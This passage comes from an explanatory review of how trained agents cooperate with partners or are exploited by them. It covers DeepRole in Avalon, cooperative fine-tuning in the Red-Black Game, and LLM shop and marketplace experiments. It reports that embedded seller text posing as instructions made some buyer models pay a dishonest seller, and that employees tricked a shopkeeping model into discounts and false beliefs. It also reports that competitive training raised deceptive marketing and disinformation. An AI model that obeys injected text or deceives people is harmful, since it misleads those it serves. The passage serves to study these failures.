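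| Game (best combined reward) | Always-cooperative agent / PPO partner | Two PPO agents | Switching agent, frozen policies | Switching agent, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (6) | 0.7 / 3.7 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt (8) | 2.9 / 3.8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma (20) | 4.9 / 8.5 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

An agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting. With the switching rule, the combined reward rose almost to the maximum in most cases. In the version with frozen policies, the PPO partner kept learning and found that it did best by cooperating. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested newcomer also kept learning against a frozen team, but unlike that team, the frozen agent here responded to being exploited.

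The switching rule works by teaching, so it needs a partner that can learn and that loses something when punished. An opponent that always defects would expose its weakness. Suppose the agent cooperates for m rounds before the threshold is reached and then defects for K rounds. It earns 0 in the first m rounds and 1 in the others, an average of

K/(m + K)

With m = 1 and K = 9, this is 0.9. The agent forgives the opponent every ten rounds and loses payoff each time, so it never reaches the guaranteed value of 1. It could fix this by defecting longer after each new offence, but then an honest mistake by a partner would reduce payoffs more.

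Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and cleaning earns no reward. An agent can also zap the other, which stops it from acting for five rounds. The always-cooperative agent and a PPO partner earned a combined reward of 18 ± 5, the switching agent and a PPO partner earned 16 ± 2, and two PPO agents earned 14 ± 5. The ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain, but there is no sign that switching helped. A zapped partner can't clean, so punishing it also reduces the agent's own harvest.

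Morri and colleagues limit the method to two players because, with more, the agent would have to identify the defector and punish only that player. Their agents also see the full state and each other's actions. A predator that walks to an empty corner after a false report has much less information for judging whether another agent has defected.

### Working out who is a friend

When only some of several other agents are hostile, the agent has to work out which ones. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays the board game Avalon, in which two of the five players are secretly spies. The spies know each other, and only one of the other three players knows who they are. In each round, the players vote on who goes on a mission. Any spy on the mission can secretly make it fail, and three failures win the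 game for the spies.

DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles. After every move, it updates them according to

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the players' moves under that assignment

and sets the probability to zero if the assignment contradicts what has happened. For example, an ordinary player who stays home knows that the two spies are among the other four players, which leaves six possible pairs. If a mission of two fails, at least one of its members must be a spy, and only five pairs remain. The probability that a given mission member is a spy rises from 1/2 to 3/5, and for each of the two players who stayed home with the observer it falls to 2/5. DeepRole refines these numbers further by considering how a spy or a loyal player would probably have voted.

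DeepRole then plans ahead by repeatedly simulating play and shifting probability towards the moves that would have worked better, using neural networks to estimate who will win from later positions. It had trained only by self-play, but in games with people on a public website, it did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent. This is the most direct evidence that one trained agent can handle partners and opponents at the same time, including ones it has never met.

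Avalon makes the problem easier in several ways. Its rules, which are built into DeepRole, fix the number of spies and give every player one of a few known roles. A failed mission proves that a spy took part. People who play Avalon spend much of the game accusing each other and defending themselves, but Serrino and colleagues left this talk out, so DeepRole infers roles only from votes and missions and never has to work out whether a message is true. The predators had to do this without knowing how many of the others were hostile, and a false report could always have been an honest mistake.

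## Do agents built on language models fail in the same way?

Unlike DeepRole, agents built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, depend almost entirely on what others write to them. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses people prefer. Unlike in the predators' training, no team of agents shares this reward. The model learns to satisfy the person it is talking to, who usually has little to gain by cheating it.

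A user can also tell a language model that the other side is an opponent. Like the red agent's flag in the door task, this instruction can change the model's behaviour without retraining.

Some of the explanation for the predators' failure also applies to agents built on language models. A high score for helpfulness doesn't guarantee any minimum score against an adversary. The model also has to learn to tell instructions from strangers' messages, because both arrive in a single stream of text, much as messages and observations entered IC3Net together. But agents that write in English don't need a private code, so failures like those of the Hanabi players from separate training runs should be less common. Betrayal is also unlikely to be new to a language model, because its training text contains many accounts of haggling and fraud.

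Training for helpfulness may also weaken agents by making them concede early, however well they can reason. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) points to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained with RLHF to agree with the people they talk to, partly because people prefer agreeable answers.

### A cooperative model among exploiters

Researchers can also train a language model specifically to cooperate. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes. Each team gets 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for 3, 5 and 10 times as much as the others.

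Hsing and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate arguments for cooperating written by a larger model, Kimi-K2, rather than training it on a shared reward. They kept only examples that favoured cooperation whatever the opponent had done, and removed any that argued for retaliation. The training therefore discouraged the retaliation that protects tit-for-tat from exploitation.

A team of five unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five trained agents cooperated in 95.6%. Much of the increase from adding one trained agent came from its arguments. When Hsing and colleagues let that agent state its vote but not argue for it, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds.

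A higher cooperation rate doesn't mean a better result for the team. Hsing and colleagues state that their main experiments used an opponent that always defects. Against that opponent, a team that always defects scores −75 points, and one that always cooperates scores −150. The untrained team cooperated 24.8% of the time and the trained team 95.6%. If cooperation was spread evenly over the rounds, the untrained team scored about −94 and the trained team about −147, which would mean the opponent exploited the trained team more.

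It is unclear, though, how many of the results come from this opponent. In one version of the test without arguments, the team cooperated in 50% of rounds and the two teams' combined score was 0. Against an opponent that always defects, the combined score is 0 in rounds where the team cooperates and negative in all others, so a team that defected half the time would have ended with a negative combined score. Unless the reported score is wrong, at least that test used a different opponent.

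Hsing and colleagues then tested the trained model, without further training, in a survival game called Sugarscape. One hundred agents on a 20×20 grid each need sugar and spice, and most have to trade to get enough of both. Two agents talk, agree on a trade and then decide separately whether to honour it. The researchers instructed all the agents to act as exploiters, giving high priority to self-interest and little to trust or fairness. One population of 100 used the trained model and the other used the unmodified one.

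| Measure | Trained model | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Deaths from old age instead of starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in time steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

The trained agents kept trading despite their instructions, so training can outweigh a model's prompt. But they weren't exploited in this test because every agent they met had the same training, and they did well by cooperating with each other. The unmodified agents were also bad at looking after themselves, since even a purely selfish agent has good reason to trade when the alternative is starvation.

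In another version, trained agents with altruistic instructions made up 20%, 40% or 50% of a population and met unmodified agents with neutral instructions. Between 76% and 83% of these encounters ended in a trade. Hsing and colleagues report the other outcomes only for the neutral agents, so the results don't show whether the trained agents traded on good terms or gave away too much. A direct test would put a few unmodified exploiters among trained agents and compare what each group ends up with.

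The same influence can also reduce cooperation. When Hsing and colleagues trained another agent to argue for defection and placed it among unmodified agents based on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. Nobody had trained these agents together on a shared reward, yet one persuasive member changed how most of them voted. Whether that hurt the team depends on the opponent, since defecting is the right choice against a team that always defects.

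### Is the model gullible or just bad at bargaining?

A model can get a poor deal because it acts on false information, accommodates the other side too readily, or bargains badly. Acting on false information is closest to misplaced trust in a message. An overly accommodating model may identify the other side's interests accurately but give them too much weight, like Savcı's team that always yielded the resource. Bad bargaining can occur even without an opponent.

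All three appeared in *Project Vend* (2025), in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were mostly employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to trick it. Anthropic reports that in the first phase they talked Claude Sonnet 3.7 into many discounts and several free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a staff discount if nearly all its customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that it would stop, but it began offering discounts again within days.

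Being too agreeable doesn't explain every profit the model missed. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. Accepting the offer would have both pleased the customer and made money.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shop better tools and made the model check prices and delivery times before answering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but the model still believed false claims. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the shop's new AI chief executive "Big Dawg". The model accepted this, and after more confusion it announced that a colleague named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive.

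Anthropic had created the chief executive, a second agent based on the same model, to impose discipline. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. This explanation fits the discounts well. The model got better at trading but remained easy to fool, which suggests that the two weaknesses have different causes. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and never ran the shop with a model that hadn't been trained to be helpful. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

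*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) separates the weaknesses better. In Microsoft's simulated market, some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. In one set of tests, a seller's description contained fake credentials, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors or text disguised as an instruction to the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often made them send every payment to the dishonest seller.

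Sonnet 4.5 still compared offers badly. Across all the models, buyers chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. A model can therefore recognize a lie and still not wait for a better price. More choice also made the results worse, even when no one tried to deceive the buyers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

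Anthropic also used Sonnet 4.5 for part of the shop's second phase, where people could still fool the shopkeeper. The difference may be that the dishonest sellers used fixed descriptions, while the employees could talk to the model for months and try something else whenever a trick failed. In this respect, the employees were more like the opponents that Gleave and colleagues trained against a frozen robot. A model's success against a prepared list of tricks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist someone who adapts.

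A second Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), gives better evidence about skill. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, though the buyer and seller were the same each time. Both models come from the same company and serve as helpful assistants, so the differences seem more likely to come from bargaining skill than from how accommodating the models are.

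Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on how often they sold an item, what they got for it or what they paid. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. However, with 69 participants the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the instructions to bargain hard, and Anthropic did not set up the market to be especially adversarial.

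*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how agents can lack skill. Agents that were told what the other side wanted described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they did not reliably get better deals. They often offered what the other side valued without getting something they valued in return. The opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement. Requiring agents to name what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

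These agents knew what the other side wanted, so misplaced trust can't explain their weak results. Sycophancy might explain why they gave without taking, but so could an inability to plan several moves ahead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, also suggests that skill matters. It compares models with an ideal negotiator that updates its beliefs correctly, and finds that more capable models realise more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

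*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes earlier studies which found that language models were more inclined than people to agree, and that GPT-4 reached significantly fewer deals when greedy or adversarial agents took part. A failed deal isn't necessarily a mistake, because walking away can be the best response to a greedy offer.

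Training on bargaining itself can also make a model eager to agree, so this tendency doesn't have to come from learning to please people. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models with 8 and 14 billion parameters first learned by imitation to be selective about deals. Reinforcement learning on the bargaining game then biased them towards closing deals, though this was a pilot study with a single training opponent. A better reward may also help. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) substantially improved models' bargaining with feedback on the value of their deals, in settings that included deception and monopoly.

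### Does training against opponents help with partners?

If a language model learned general skills from games, training in cooperative games might help it in competitive ones, or the reverse. *SPIRAL* (2025) introduced a method in which a model plays text versions of zero-sum games against itself and learns from wins and losses. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *STRATAGEM* by giving more weight to games in which GPT-4 judged that the model's reasoning used general principles, such as expected value, instead of tricks specific to one game.

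Feng and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, only three more problems out of 30. The model also improved on tests of programming and general reasoning. It took all of these tests alone, so they don't show whether competitive training makes a model a better or worse partner.

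Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained similar models on both kinds of game. One specialist learned tic-tac-toe, another Kuhn poker, and a third a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues then tested all three models on all three games and on a harder version of each. The models faced search programs or equilibrium strategies in the competitive games and played with copies of themselves in Hanabi.

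The table gives normalised scores, where higher is better. In competitive games, the first number is the score when moving first and the second is the score when moving second.

| Game | Tic-tac-toe specialist | Poker specialist | Hanabi specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 71.9 / 7.4 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 26.8 / 5.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 72.5 / 9.3 |
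| Leduc Hold'em (harder poker) | 58.4 / 27.7 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 37.4 / 55.1 |
| Small Hanabi | 50.5 | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Harder Hanabi | 29.8 | 29.4 | 33.9 |

Skills did transfer from competition to cooperation. The tic-tac-toe specialist scored about 90% as high in small Hanabi as the model trained on that game, and its Hanabi score rose as it learned tic-tac-toe. But it played Hanabi only with a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show how well it would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

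Transfer from cooperation to competition was less even. The Hanabi specialist played tic-tac-toe almost as well as the others when it moved first, but much worse when it moved second and had to block the opponent's threats. Moving second, it scored 7.4, while the poker specialist scored 25.5, although neither had trained on tic-tac-toe. Connect Four shows the same pattern.

We would expect this if shared rewards give a model little practice at defending itself. The poker results are less consistent with that explanation, because the Hanabi specialist did better than the tic-tac-toe specialist when moving second in both versions of poker. Chance may also play a large part. When Yuan and colleagues changed one detail of the training method, the poker specialist's scores in Leduc Hold'em fell by about 30 points.

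A model trained on all three games at once was the most consistent. Yuan and colleagues report that it improved on the original model by up to 28.7% in the harder poker game and 22.9% in the harder Hanabi. They also tested the models in two systems where several agents answer questions, one through debate and the other through collaboration. The model trained on all three games had the best average in both. It scored 75.96% in the debate system, compared with 72.45% for the original model, and 82.15% in the collaborative system, compared with 79.14%.

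Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive training helps most in debate and cooperative training in collaboration. The averages only partly support this, since the poker and Hanabi specialists both scored 81.54% in the collaborative system. The debate test also doesn't measure how well an agent does against an opponent, because it counts only whether the system's final answer is correct.

In one comparison, varied opponents mattered more than the kind of reward. A poker specialist that trained against a fixed expert instead of itself still scored 76.2 in Kuhn poker when it moved first, but exactly 0 in each of the other five games, including both versions of Hanabi. Like the predators' 0.0, these scores are hard to explain by poor strategy alone, because a bad player would still win sometimes. The model may have stopped producing legal moves.

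### Competition and honesty

Competitive training can make a model better at winning but less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
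| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models became less honest even when El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. Like Blumenkamp and Prorok's newcomer, the models were not directly rewarded for lying. The percentages are relative increases, so even the largest could mean only a few false posts if there were few to begin with.

The result suggests that a model that trusts what it reads can be misled even by agents that have no goal of deceiving it. A seller trained only to sell more may learn to mislead buyers. Training a helpful model to compete could protect it from bad deals, but might also make it less trustworthy to its own partners.

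### Has anyone run the full test?

A full test would involve training a language model on a shared reward, freezing it, and having it face an opponent that can send it messages. Each study above covers only part of this.

| Model tested | Shared reward in training | Opponent in the test | Messages from the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-14B in Sugarscape | No, imitation | Only agents with the same training | Yes |
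| Claude in the office shop | No, general assistant training | Employees seeking discounts or trying to trick it | Yes |
| Buyers in Magentic Marketplace | No, general training | Dishonest sellers | Yes |
| Hanabi specialist | Yes | Search programs and equilibrium strategies | No |

The Hanabi specialist comes closest to testing this failure in language models. It was trained on a shared reward and then faced opponents without further training, but those opponents could not send it messages and had not practised against it. The competitive games also had different rules from Hanabi, so a low score could reflect the unfamiliar game as much as the unfamiliar opponent. It remains uncertain whether any study has combined all these conditions with language models.
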